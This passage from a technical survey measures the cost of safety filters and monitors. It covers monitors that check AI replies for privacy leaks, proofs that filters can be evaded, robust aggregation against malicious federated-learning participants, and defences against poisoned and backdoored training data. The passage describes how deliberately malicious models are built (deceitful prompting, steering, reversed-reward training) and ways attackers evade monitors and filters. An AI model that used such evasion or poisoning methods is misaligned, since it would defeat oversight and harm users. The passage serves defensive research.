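Xu measured monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations they block and the share of clean runs they approve. This cannot exceed $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, which restates the basic limit. To make $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ exactly 0, Xu drew two values at random from the same pool and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the customer. All nine language models Xu tested as monitors scored close to 50%, as the limit requires.

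Xu then supplied a second run, made after changing the other customer's data. Given both runs, the monitors averaged 90.0% with an explicit rule for comparing them and 65.8% without one. When Xu instead prompted them to predict the second run and apply the rule to their prediction, they averaged 50.4%. The predicted value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, mostly because the monitors repeated the value from the first run.

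A further experiment separated errors caused by missing information from errors caused by the detector. Xu made some leaks obvious by having the system give the wrong type of value, such as a blood group in place of an address. When every leak was of this kind, the distance was 1 and a 20-line program scored 100%, but the language models averaged only 60.9%. Xu then added one sentence to the instructions, asking whether the value was of the right kind. The average of seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, although the sentence gave no new information about the run. At a distance of 0, it made no real difference. The most capable models in the test included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both well behind the best available in September 2026, so current models may make better use of the signal, though they would still be at chance at a distance of 0.

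A second run can create false positives. Language models often word the same answer differently each time, so a monitor that flags any difference will flag many clean runs. In a test where the reply could also leak something in a passing remark, monitors that compared only the requested value flagged 0.9% of clean runs but caught only 1.4% of those leaks. Monitors told to compare everything caught 90.4% of the leaks and flagged 75.7% of clean runs. The extra run also needs computing time, and the operator has to be able to repeat the request with other data. The benefit also varied by property. For sycophancy, two runs and a rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

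According to Xu, no single run can prove that such a violation occurred, but a monitor that checks only one run can sometimes do better than chance. Proof is impossible because a compliant system could have produced the same run. If leaking systems tend to produce odd-looking replies, though, the monitor can still catch many leaks without proving any of them.

### Limits of computation

Sometimes a text contains enough information to identify it as harmful, but extracting that information takes more computing than the filter has. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen, assuming that certain cryptographic puzzles take a minimum amount of computing time to solve. Much of modern cryptography depends on assumptions of this kind. The paper shows that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a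 language model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the harmless ones. Such a filter could stop those prompts only by blocking harmless ones as well.

They proved a similar result for filters that check a model's answers. It holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model, but it concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain clients. They note that a filter on answers is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

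Giving the filter more computing time might overcome these limits, but it would not remove the overlap between $P$ and $Q$. When an honest user and a malicious one type the same words, no amount of computing can distinguish them from the words alone. In the first theorem of Ball and colleagues, the model responds differently to harmful and harmless prompts, so a filter with as much computing time as the model, or with access to its internal workings, might be able to tell them apart.

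The best attainable detector has no limit on computing time, so this kind of loss counts as part of the detector cost. Better modelling alone may not remove it. The developer may have to spend more on running the filter, but most developers prefer filters that are much cheaper than the models they check. Ball and colleagues give the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter model with about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

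### How far the proofs apply to ordinary traffic

Ball and colleagues prove that a model with this weakness exists, not that any model in use has it. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), they acknowledged that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but argued that weaknesses in cryptography which once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone against a skilled attacker, but it is weak evidence about the safety tax, because the theorems don't establish how often anyone would send such prompts or how many honest requests a developer would have to block in response.

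The total variation limit, by contrast, applies to any pair of distributions, including those of a real product, but nobody knows the total variation distance between them. Testing a filter shows only that the distance is at least $1 - f - m$, where $f$ is the false positive rate and $m$ is the miss rate. On their harder test set, O'Brien and colleagues' term list missed about 2% of the documents on the target topic and wrongly removed about 69% of the others, so the distance is at least about 0.29. It could be almost 1. To show that it is smaller, someone has to find texts that occur in both groups and estimate how common they are in each. Without such evidence, a developer can't cite the limit to show that a filter's false positives are unavoidable.

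Measuring how well harmful and harmless text can be told apart for one group of users doesn't settle the question for another. Schnell describes a 2023 study in which seven detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers. Another team built detectors for essays from a standardised exam and reported almost perfect separation, with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. The two teams tested different detectors on different populations. Malicious users can also copy the wording of honest ones, which shrinks the distance between harmful and harmless requests. But an attacker who asks only what a student would ask may get only the help a student would get, which limits the benefit of the disguise.

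## Proofs about telling malicious from honest contributors

In shared training, a filter has to judge contributors whose data it never sees. Hospitals, for example, may want to train one model together without showing each other their patients' records. They can do this through federated learning, in which a central server coordinates $n$ participants. Each round has three steps:

1. The server sends the current model to every participant.
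2. Each participant trains the model briefly on its own data and sends back an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters.
3. The server combines the $n$ updates into one, changes the model accordingly and begins the next round.

Suppose that $f$ of the participants are malicious. The proofs usually assume that these participants can send any numbers, work together and know everything about the system, while the server doesn't know who they are. Researchers call such participants Byzantine, after a problem about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. If the server averages the updates, a single attacker can shift the result by any amount.

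With a perfect detector, the server would average the $n-f$ honest updates and ignore the rest. Many of the proofs measure a defence by its distance from that average, so they are directly relevant to the safety tax. The distance reflects both false positives and misses, as does the score of a defended run. None of the distance is rule cost, because the honest average is the target.

### Which honest updates the rules discard

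Servers can replace the plain average with a robust rule, which limits the influence of unusual updates. One such rule, the trimmed mean, handles each parameter separately. It sorts the $n$ values that participants sent, discards the $g$ largest and the $g$ smallest, and averages the rest, where $g$ is the number of attackers the server prepares for. With 20 participants and $g=2$, it discards four values for every parameter. If two attackers send huge values, it removes those two and the two smallest honest values. If nobody is attacking, all four discarded values are honest.

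The median also handles each parameter separately, but it keeps only the middle value, or the average of the middle two when $n$ is even. With 20 participants, it ignores the size of the other 18 values.

Krum compares whole updates. For each one, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-g-2$ nearest others, and it keeps the single update with the lowest total. With 20 participants, two of them malicious, Krum discards at least 17 honest updates in every round.

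Discarding honest updates does little harm when they are nearly alike, since any one of them is close to the average. It does more harm when participants' data differ. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example with no attackers, in which roughly half the participants send +1 and the rest send −1. With 21 participants, 11 of whom send −1, the true average is about −0.05. The median and Krum both return −1, the same result as if the other ten participants were left out.

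The trimmed mean works well in that example because it removes the same number of values from each end. It works badly when a few unusual participants all differ from the rest in the same direction, as attackers may also do.

### Why unusual honest data can pass for an attack

Suppose that 18 of 20 participants send 0 for a parameter and two send 1. The two who sent 1 may be attackers, in which case the honest average is 0. Or they may be hospitals that treat a rare disease, while the two attackers are among the 18 who sent 0, in which case the honest average is 2/18, or about 0.11. The server receives the same numbers from the same participants either way, so any rule gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one. More computing doesn't help, just as it doesn't help with a dual-use question that honest and malicious users word identically.

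Attackers can exploit this. In what Karimireddy and colleagues call a mimic attack, all the attackers copy one honest participant. The server can't tell the copies from the original, and that participant's data gets too much weight in the model.

The example also yields an exact limit. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) defines a rule's robustness by a number $\kappa$. Write $\hat{x}$ for the rule's output, $\bar{x}$ for the honest average and $S$ for the spread, meaning the average squared distance of the honest updates from $\bar{x}$. The rule has robustness $\kappa$ if

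$$\|\hat{x}-\bar{x}\|^2 \le \kappa\, S$$

whichever $f$ participants are malicious. A perfect detector has $\kappa=0$. A $\kappa$ of 1 allows an error as large as the server would typically make by picking one honest update at random.

In an example with 20 participants, two of them attackers, 18 participants send 0 and two send 1. If the two who sent 1 are the attackers, the honest updates are all 0 and their spread is zero, so a rule with any finite $\kappa$ must return 0. If those two are honest, the rule receives the same updates and still returns 0, which misses the honest average by 1/9. The squared error is then 1/81 and the spread is 8/81, so $\kappa$ is at least 1/8. For $n$ participants and $f$ attackers, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of $f/(n-2f)$. In the example, even the best rule can therefore miss the honest average by about 35% of the typical distance between an honest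 update and that average.

This is information cost, because no rule that sees only the updates can avoid it. Existing rules may do worse. For the same 20 participants, *Fixing by Mixing* gives upper limits on $\kappa$ of 0.84 for the trimmed mean, 5.06 for the median and 6.75 for Krum. These limits allow a considerable detector cost, but they don't prove that Krum is worse than the trimmed mean on any particular data.

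Making the updates more alike before applying the rule can recover some of that loss. Bucketing, from Karimireddy and colleagues, averages the updates within small random groups of participants. Groups of two halve the spread, but one attacker spoils a whole group, so two attackers among 20 participants can become two spoiled groups among ten. Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of its $n-g$ nearest updates, including itself. With two attackers, this hardly changes Krum's guarantee for 20 participants, but for 1,000 participants it lowers the guaranteed $\kappa$ from about 6 to about 0.11.

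### A floor that more training cannot remove

Errors in single rounds might be expected to cancel out over a long training run. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that they need not. The server is looking for the model with the lowest average loss on honest participants' data. At that model the honest average of the gradients, which give the slope of the loss, is zero. Write $\delta$ for the malicious fraction $f/n$ and $\zeta^2$ for the largest spread of the honest gradients. For any training method, there are honest participants and attackers for which

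$$\|\text{honest average gradient}\|^2 \;\ge\; c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$$

at the end of training, where $c$ is a fixed constant. The loss stays above its minimum by a related amount. The proof again rests on two situations that look identical to the server but have different best models, so the floor doesn't depend on how long the server trains or how many gradients it collects.

Recruiting more participants doesn't remove the floor either if the malicious fraction stays the same. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) notes that its limit on a robust rule's error stays positive even with infinitely many participants. That limit falls to zero if there are no attackers, or if all honest updates are identical and in the majority.

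Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, objected that this theory describes variety among participants too crudely. It needs one number, $\zeta^2$, that caps the spread for every possible model, and even simple problems may have no such cap. Take two participants who fit a line through the origin with slope $\theta$. If one has a gradient of $\theta$ and the other a gradient of 0, the spread is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ does. They therefore allowed the spread to be as large as

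$$G^2 + B^2\,\|\text{honest average gradient}\|^2$$

where $G^2$ covers the disagreement that remains at the best model, and $B^2$ the extra disagreement when the model is far from it. The floor on the squared gradient then becomes

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

and no method can guarantee anything once the malicious fraction reaches $1/(2+B^2)$. Earlier theory had put this breakdown point at one half. If $B^2=2$, it is one quarter, or five attackers among 20 participants. With four attackers, the fraction in the middle of the formula is 1, compared with 0.33 if $B=0$. This explains a pattern in one of the team's own tests, in which each participant held images of only one handwritten digit and several robust rules failed once more than a quarter of participants were malicious.

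*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides the final error into a permanent part caused by attackers and a part that more training removes. It proves that, for the least favourable rule with a given $\kappa$, the permanent part of the squared gradient is at least proportional to $\kappa\zeta^2$. It also presents methods that match this limit for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. For strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum, the method's error can exceed the limit by a factor that depends on how stretched the bowl is.

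The same paper found that imperfect robust rules also slow training. Without attackers, each participant has less work to do as more join, because averaging cancels the random noise in their updates. With an imperfect robust rule, part of that work doesn't shrink as more participants join, even if everyone's data come from the same source. This slowdown isn't part of the tax in the narrow sense.

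None of these lower bounds translates directly into accuracy points, because they assume worst-case participants and apply to gradients and losses rather than to what a model can do. The proofs identify what widens the capability gap between a real filter and a perfect detector, but measuring that gap for a given system requires an experiment.

### When every participant's data come from the same source

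The floor is much lower if honest participants differ only by chance. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assumed that every honest participant has $k$ examples drawn independently from one common source. They measured the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones, without squaring it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, no method can guarantee an error below

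$$\frac{f/n}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{kn}}$$

The first term is the error the attackers add, and the second is ordinary sampling error, which would remain with a perfect detector. The attackers' term shrinks as each participant collects more data, because honest updates become more alike and an attacker has to stay closer to them to go unnoticed. With 20 participants, two attackers and 10,000 examples each, the attackers' term is 0.001 and the sampling term is about 0.0022. The attackers' term is larger only when $f$ exceeds $\sqrt{n}$, which here means five attackers or more.

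The trimmed mean achieves this rate for strongly convex losses if extreme gradients are rare enough. The median needs a weaker condition on the gradients, but its error has an extra term of order $1/k$, which matters when each participant has few examples.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) points out that dividing the same data among more participants can make a different learning problem harder. The same is true in the formula above. If the 200,000 examples belong to 2,000 participants with 100 each, and a tenth of them are still malicious, the sampling term stays at 0.0022 but the attackers' term rises from 0.001 to 0.01.

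Hospitals with different patients, or companies with different customers, don't meet the assumption of a common source. The differences between hospitals' patients remain even when more data makes each hospital's update reflect its own patients more precisely.

### Preparing for too many attackers, or too few

The proofs so far assume the server knows how many attackers to prepare for. In practice it has to guess. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) worked out how much harm a wrong guess does.

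Setting $g$ below the number of attackers can ruin training. If the server uses a trimmed mean with $g=2$ on 20 participants, and three attackers each send a value of one million, the rule discards two of those values and averages the third with 15 honest ones. This shifts the result by about 62,500, and the attackers can make the shift as large as they like. Chen, Zhang and Huang proved that the loss can then grow without limit, whatever the starting point and however small the fixed step size. They proved only that some rules fail this way. The median, for instance, has no $g$ to set and tolerates any number of attackers short of half.

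Guessing too high has a limited but unavoidable cost. If a rule prepares for $g$ attackers when there are really $f$, and $g$ is at least $f$, then

$$\kappa \ge \frac{g}{n-f-g}$$

A variation on the earlier example shows where the formula comes from. A rule designed for $g$ attackers must return 0 whenever $n-g$ participants send 0, because those participants may be all the honest ones. Suppose the $g$ participants who sent 1 are honest and the $f$ real attackers sent 0. A share $p=g/(n-f)$ of the honest participants sent 1, so the honest average is $p$ and the spread is $p(1-p)$. The rule returns 0, so its squared error is $p^2$. Dividing by the spread gives $p/(1-p)$, which equals $g/(n-f-g)$.

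The table gives this lower limit for 20 participants.

| Attackers the rule prepares for | Limit if nobody attacks | Limit if two attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 0 | unlimited error |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

With two real attackers, preparing for eight instead of two raises the limit on the squared error from 0.125 to 0.8 times the spread. The error itself can then reach about 89% of the typical distance between an honest update and the honest average, up from about 35%. At 0.8, having 18 honest participants rather than one may help little.

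The lower limit also applies to the whole training run, where the final squared gradient can stay above $g/(n-f-g)$ times the spread of the honest gradients. Chen, Zhang and Huang also showed that Krum combined with nearest-neighbour mixing keeps $\kappa$ below 84 times the lower limit. This proves that the formula is correct up to a constant factor, but 84 is a large factor. For 20 participants and $f=g=2$, it puts the best attainable $\kappa$ between 0.125 and 10.5, although the trimmed mean's guarantee lowers the upper end to 0.84.

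The cost when nobody attacks matters most for a system that is rarely attacked. In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved that the worst-case error without attackers grows with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate, and they found the same tension in the convergence of gradient descent. With $f=0$, the lower limit on this error is $g/(n-g)$, and the trimmed mean meets it exactly. Its worst-case cost is therefore entirely information cost, and no other rule with the same tolerance can guarantee a lower one. The median's worst-case cost is always that of a rule designed to tolerate the largest possible number of attackers, shown in the bottom row of the table.

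An experiment by Chen, Zhang and Huang is consistent with this. They trained an image classifier with 16 simulated participants and a trimmed mean. With no attackers, preparing for four lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 48.5% when the participants had very different mixes of images, but only from 80.2% to 77.9% when the mixes were nearly the same. With four attackers and very different mixes, preparing for three gave 11.5% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Preparing for four gave 54.6%, and preparing for seven gave 43.7%. The attackers sent only random noise, so the experiment is a better test of how much accuracy is lost by preparing for attackers than of how well it protects against them.

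A server that can't rule out four attackers has good reason to prepare for four, because underestimating the number does much more harm than overestimating it. This preparation leaves the honest participants worse off in every round, including rounds when nobody attacks. Better information about the number of attackers would reduce that harm even if it didn't identify any of them.

### What lowers the floor

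The two-situation argument need not apply if the server has information besides the updates. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) gives the server a small set of trusted examples. In each round the server tests every submitted model on these examples, sorts the models into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages only the low-loss group. The safety argument is simplest if the server keeps only the best model. That model does at least as well on the trusted examples as the best honest one, so the server keeps an attacker's model only if it performs well on them. The remaining error depends on how closely the trusted examples represent the real task, and a larger trusted set reduces it.

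This method works even if most participants are malicious, which no rule that uses only the updates can guarantee. But it assumes that the server and at least one participant are honest, that everyone takes part in every round, and that the participants' data and the trusted examples come from the same or a similar source. The last assumption removes most of the variety that causes the floor. A hospital with unusual patients could submit an honest model that does badly on the trusted examples, and the server would discard it. Because the method always looks for two groups, it can also discard honest models when nobody is attacking.

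Trusted data that cover every participant would solve this problem. Karimireddy and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a server can overcome differences between participants if it holds the entire training dataset, as when a company spreads its own training over rented computers. Hospitals can't use this solution because they can't hand over their data, which is why they use federated learning.

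Making participants less varied lowers the floor, since halving $\zeta^2$ halves $\delta\zeta^2$. The obvious way to do this is to admit only similar participants, but the formulas then make the result look better than it is, because they measure the distance from the average of the honest participants who remain and omit what the model would have learned from those left out. For example, excluding a hospital that treats a rare disease lowers the calculated floor but adds to the tax.

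A larger model may reduce the disagreement without excluding anyone. If one model can fit all the honest participants' data, every honest gradient is zero at that model, so $G^2=0$ and the floor disappears. Near the end of training, honest updates become very similar and an attacker's stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the true optimum, as long as the malicious fraction is small compared with $1/B^2$. They argue that most realistic systems have models large enough for this. A larger model doesn't help when honest participants want different answers to the same input, because no single model can give all of them.

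A gentler approach is to give participants different weights instead of treating everyone who passes the filter equally. After a filter has removed some participants, those who remain may have too few examples of some category, and equal weights do nothing to correct this. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) proposed learning the weights $w_i$ together with the model $\theta$:

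$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad 0\le w_i\le t$$

Here $\ell_i$ is participant $i$'s loss, and at most $s$ of the weights may be above zero. If $s=n-g$ and $t=1/(n-g)$, the only possible solution excludes $g$ participants and weights the others equally, which is ordinary exclusion. A larger $t$ lets the weights vary.

The guarantee assumes that the developer has chosen $s$ well, that attackers are fewer than half, that the spread of honest updates is limited, and that the server clips updates so that no malicious one is longer than the longest honest one. Even then, the error bound grows with the variety among participants, so reweighting doesn't remove the floor. Reweighting also still excludes suspects, by giving them a weight of zero. Minimising a weighted loss tends to give more weight to participants whose data the model already fits, so an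 honest participant with difficult data may be among those excluded.

The floor also depends on what attackers can do. The proofs above assume they can send any update, but some attackers can only corrupt their own training data and must then compute the update correctly. *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that these weaker attackers do less damage to a model's performance on new data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers attackers who can only mislabel their examples. It shows that the limit on a robust rule's error grows with the differences between honest participants, whereas the limit for the plain average depends on the fraction of attackers and on how far false labels can move an update. When honest participants differ enough, the plain average has the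 lower limit, so a server that could ensure participants computed their updates correctly might do better with no filter.

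## Experiments on defences against poisoned contributions

Proofs limit what a defence can guarantee in the worst case, but they don't show how much capability a model loses to a particular filter. Researchers can measure that loss directly if they plant the poison themselves, because they then know the true label of every item and can count false positives and misses without relying on a judge. They can also reproduce a perfect detector's result by training without the items they planted.

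Because the researchers know which items are poisoned, they can do two other runs. In one, they remove only the poison that the real filter caught and keep the honest items it discarded by mistake. Any improvement over the filtered system is the harm done by the false positives, and any remaining gap from perfect removal is the harm done by the misses. In the other, they delete as many items as the filter did, but at random. This controls for the size of the training set, which every filter shrinks, because a smaller set could weaken an attack or lower a score regardless of which items are missing.

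Early experiments showed a large difference between a real filter and an idealised one. In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues added poison equal to 30% of the clean data to a set of handwritten digits. An oracle defender, which knows the true class centres, kept the error rate at or below 4% against every attack the team tried. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the error rate reached 40%. Even the oracle gave little protection on film reviews, where 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained almost 90,000 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, so an attacker could do a lot of damage while staying close to the centre. In 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang defeated a wider range of data-cleaning methods on simple classification tasks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*.

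### One malicious model among six

Yang and colleagues planted a malicious model rather than malicious data. Their five honest models came from Qwen2.5-7B, and they made the sixth malicious in one of four ways:

- Prompting: they instructed it to be deceitful and to answer wrongly from time to time.
- Steering: they added a harmful direction to its internal activations while it ran.
- Fine-tuning: they trained it on wrong or unsafe answers.
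- Reinforcement learning: they reversed the reward, so that training favoured the answers a reward model rated worst.

Scores fell most in groups that used a router, because a router that chooses the malicious model lets it write the whole answer. Steering cut the average score over ten tests from 60.7% to 49.3% with a language model as the router, and from 54.5% to 36.4% with a graph neural network. Averaging the models' next-word predictions diluted the malicious model's influence, and the average score did not fall. The score also did not fall with a merging method that adds a model only if performance improves, which is in effect a built-in filter.

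The team tested defences on the two routers and on two forms of discussion. In a debate, each model revises its answer after reading the others, and in the feedback method, the models comment on one another's answers. Some defences used a supervisor, which was either a reward model or Qwen2.5-7B acting as a judge. Without a supervisor, models in a discussion voted on which model to exclude, the language-model router picked at random between its top two choices, and the graph router used its second choice when it had low confidence in its first.

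The table averages their results over five tests, in percent. The perfect-removal column is the benign-only group.

| Method and attack | Perfect removal | Attacked | No supervisor | Language-model supervisor | Reward-model supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model router, steering | 56.5 | 45.4 | 45.7 | 57.0 | 55.2 |
| Language-model router, reversed reward | 56.5 | 47.8 | 48.3 | 57.2 | 54.8 |
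| Graph router, steering | 54.4 | 30.9 | 50.2 | 54.9 | 54.6 |
| Graph router, reversed reward | 54.4 | 39.0 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 54.9 |
| Debate, steering | 50.9 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| Debate, reversed reward | 50.9 | 50.0 | 53.7 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| Feedback, steering | 45.2 | 40.6 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 51.0 |
| Feedback, reversed reward | 45.2 | 44.8 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 48.1 |

The language-model supervisor beat perfect removal in every row, which is possible because the benign group was not the best group available. Qwen2.5-7B alone, before fine-tuning, scored 93.6% on the programming test, while the benign group scored 64.3% with the graph router and the same with feedback. A supervisor can recover some of the lost performance by disabling weak programmers, and supervised groups reached 76.4% with the graph router and 87.9% with feedback. These gains come from better teamwork and would probably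 appear without an attacker.

The missing filter-only run would have measured the effect of supervision without an attack. If supervision alone raised the honest group with the language-model router from 56.5% to 60%, the supervised group's 57.0% under attack would be three points below the same supervisor's result without an attack, even though it is above the perfect-detector result.

The averages also hide a loss of safety. CocoNot tests whether a system declines improper requests. With the graph router, the benign group scored 61.3% on it and the attacked groups scored 16.8% and 18.4%. No defence raised the score above 49.5%, which closes at most 73% of the gap. The paper instead reports the defended score as a share of the benign score, which is 81%. With the same supervisors, general knowledge scores reached as much as 64.3%, compared with 53.8% for the benign group, and this gain cancels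 the safety loss in the average. In the feedback method with the reversed-reward model, CocoNot scores were slightly lower with each of the three defences than with none.

Picking at random between the router's top two choices lowered the programming score by more than the attack had. Part of that loss may come from passing over a good honest model for a weaker one, which is a kind of false positive. Part may come from picking the malicious model, since both malicious models tested scored zero on programming by themselves. Yang and colleagues didn't count how often either happened. The test has only 140 questions, so the drop is 16 answers.

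The attacks were also easier to catch than a careful attacker's would be. The team trained the malicious model on a reward model's reversed scores, then used the same reward model as a supervisor. The malicious model had in effect learned to give the answers this supervisor would score lowest. In a debate, a careful attacker could give a good first answer and do its damage in later rounds, after the supervisor had finished scoring.

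### Poisoned pictures and captions

In most poisoning experiments, researchers plant poisoned data. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, studied models that learn from images paired with text. An attacker here usually wants something narrow, such as a model that misdescribes one kind of object or one with a backdoor, meaning that it misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger. The model otherwise works normally, so a single score can't capture both the attack's success and any damage to the model's ordinary work. The team therefore measured how often the attack succeeded separately from how well the model did its ordinary task, which they call clean performance.

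The TraceGuard filter relies on a small amount of poison having to push the model in the same direction many times. Poisoned image-caption pairs therefore tend to have something in common, even when each looks harmless alone. The filter checks, for example, whether similar images have similar captions, how often a phrase recurs, and whether deleting a phrase would make a caption fit its neighbours better. It ranks the pairs in five ways and looks for those near the top of several rankings. How much it removes depends on how sharply that group stands out, so the developer doesn't have to guess the amount of poison.

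Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data, though the share of clean data removed ranged from 0% to 16.2% depending on the attack. The rival filter that removed the most poison uses an AI model to check whether image and text agree. It removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data.

Some rival defences protected the model about as well as TraceGuard but had very different effects on its capability. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to the undefended model, with the rival's figure first and TraceGuard's second.

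| Attack | Rival defence | Fall in attack score | Change in clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Poison | RoCLIP, which re-pairs images and captions during training | 20.8 / 19.8 | −59.0 / −0.5 |
| MP-Nav | RobustIT, which constrains training | 94.3 / 93.7 | −36.8 / −14.2 |
| VL-Trojan | RobustIT | 96.6 / 96.1 | −92.4 / −1.2 |
| VL-Trojan | CLIPScore, which drops poorly matched pairs | 96.1 / 96.1 | −1.5 / −1.2 |
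| C² Attack | CleanCLIP, which repairs the trained model | 91.8 / 92.9 | +3.5 / −4.6 |

RobustIT lowered the model's performance by 92 points on VL-Trojan, which ruined the model, so it is a weak standard of comparison there. The much simpler CLIPScore filter did almost exactly as well as TraceGuard on the same attack. CleanCLIP protected the model from C² Attack and improved its clean performance.

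Li and colleagues ran the perfect detector on four attacks that had left either a high attack score or a large loss of clean performance. In a separate test on the same attacks, they removed only the poison that TraceGuard had caught. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Attack | No removal | TraceGuard | Caught poison only | All poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
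| Shadowcast | 97.2 / 90.2 | 0.2 / 72.0 | 0.2 / 69.7 | 0.2 / 69.5 |
| MP-Nav | 94.3 / 88.3 | 0.8 / 74.5 | 0.2 / 69.7 | 0.2 / 70.2 |
| TokenSwap | 76.8 / 55.0 | 6.3 / 93.9 | 6.5 / 93.9 | 1.1 / 98.9 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 81.2 / 83.0 | 91.7 / 81.6 | 79.0 / 85.0 | 1.6 / 84.7 |

Against Shadowcast and MP-Nav, TraceGuard appears to lower clean accuracy by 14 to 18 points, but the perfect detector lowers it by 18 to 21. The loss therefore comes from the filtering rule, and better detection would not recover it. The poisoned pairs were presumably also useful for the ordinary task.

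For TokenSwap, by contrast, the whole shortfall comes from poison that TraceGuard missed. Removing that poison raised accuracy by five points, whereas restoring the clean examples that TraceGuard had wrongly removed made no difference.

On ToxicTextCLIP, missing poison and removing honest examples both did harm. TraceGuard caught about 91% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 92% of the time. Restoring the wrongly removed examples raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered the attack's success rate to 79%, perhaps because honest examples counteract the remaining poison. The attack stopped only when the rest of the poison was removed.

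Each of these figures comes from one training run, and runs can differ a lot. In the team's main comparison, TokenSwap still succeeded 39.2% of the time after TraceGuard, compared with 6.3% here.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for three other attacks and added random deletion. One of these attacks, BadCLIP++, succeeded 88.7% of the time with no removal and 88.8% after random deletion. TraceGuard removed the same number of examples as random deletion but cut the success rate to 4.2%, so the protection clearly came from choosing the right examples. The perfect detector cut it to 5.6%. Clean accuracy was 98.1% with no removal, 94.5% with TraceGuard and 94.1% with the perfect detector, so again perfect detection would not have recovered any of the accuracy lost with TraceGuard.

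TraceGuard does less well when nobody is attacking. It removed 5% to 10% of the examples from poison-free data with a single source, and 20% from a mixture of four sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41.4% of the examples from one source and 5.7% from another, although each source had contributed the same number. A contributor whose data look unusual beside everyone else's, like the hospital that treats a rare disease, can therefore lose a much larger share than the average.

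TraceGuard's recall is also fragile. It depends on a public model that converts images and text into numbers, and replacing that model with a closely related one cut recall on BadCLIP++ from 100% to 1%. In another test, an attacker who knew how the filter worked spread the poison over two alternative wordings. Recall on that attack fell from 100% to 12.7%, and false positives rose from 5.3% to 9.9%.

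### What a few verified examples add

TraceGuard needs no examples labelled as clean or poisoned. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) asked how much a few expert-checked examples help a filter. Their default was 22 checked images out of 50,000: two clean ones from each of ten classes, and two poisoned ones.

Earlier defences of this kind used 100 to 10,000 examples, all of them clean. Clean examples show a filter what honest data look like, so it has to treat anything unusual as suspect. Confirmed poisoned examples also show it what poison looks like. In the loss formula, the expert's verdicts are new information, so they can reduce the information cost as well as the detector cost.

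SAGE first trains a network on a separate set of images to place similar images close together. For each unverified image $i$, it then computes

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where the sums run over the verified images, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between images $i$ and $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The larger $\tau$ is, the more the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least one half. It doesn't fit any parameters to the 22 verified images, which are too few to train a classifier on.

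Han and colleagues tested SAGE against three attacks that slightly alter images but keep their correct labels, aiming to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. In every setting, SAGE caught an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and kept the attacks' success rate at 5% or less. It removed 769 to 995 images, of which a third to a half were clean, but these made up only about 0.5% to 1% of all the clean images.

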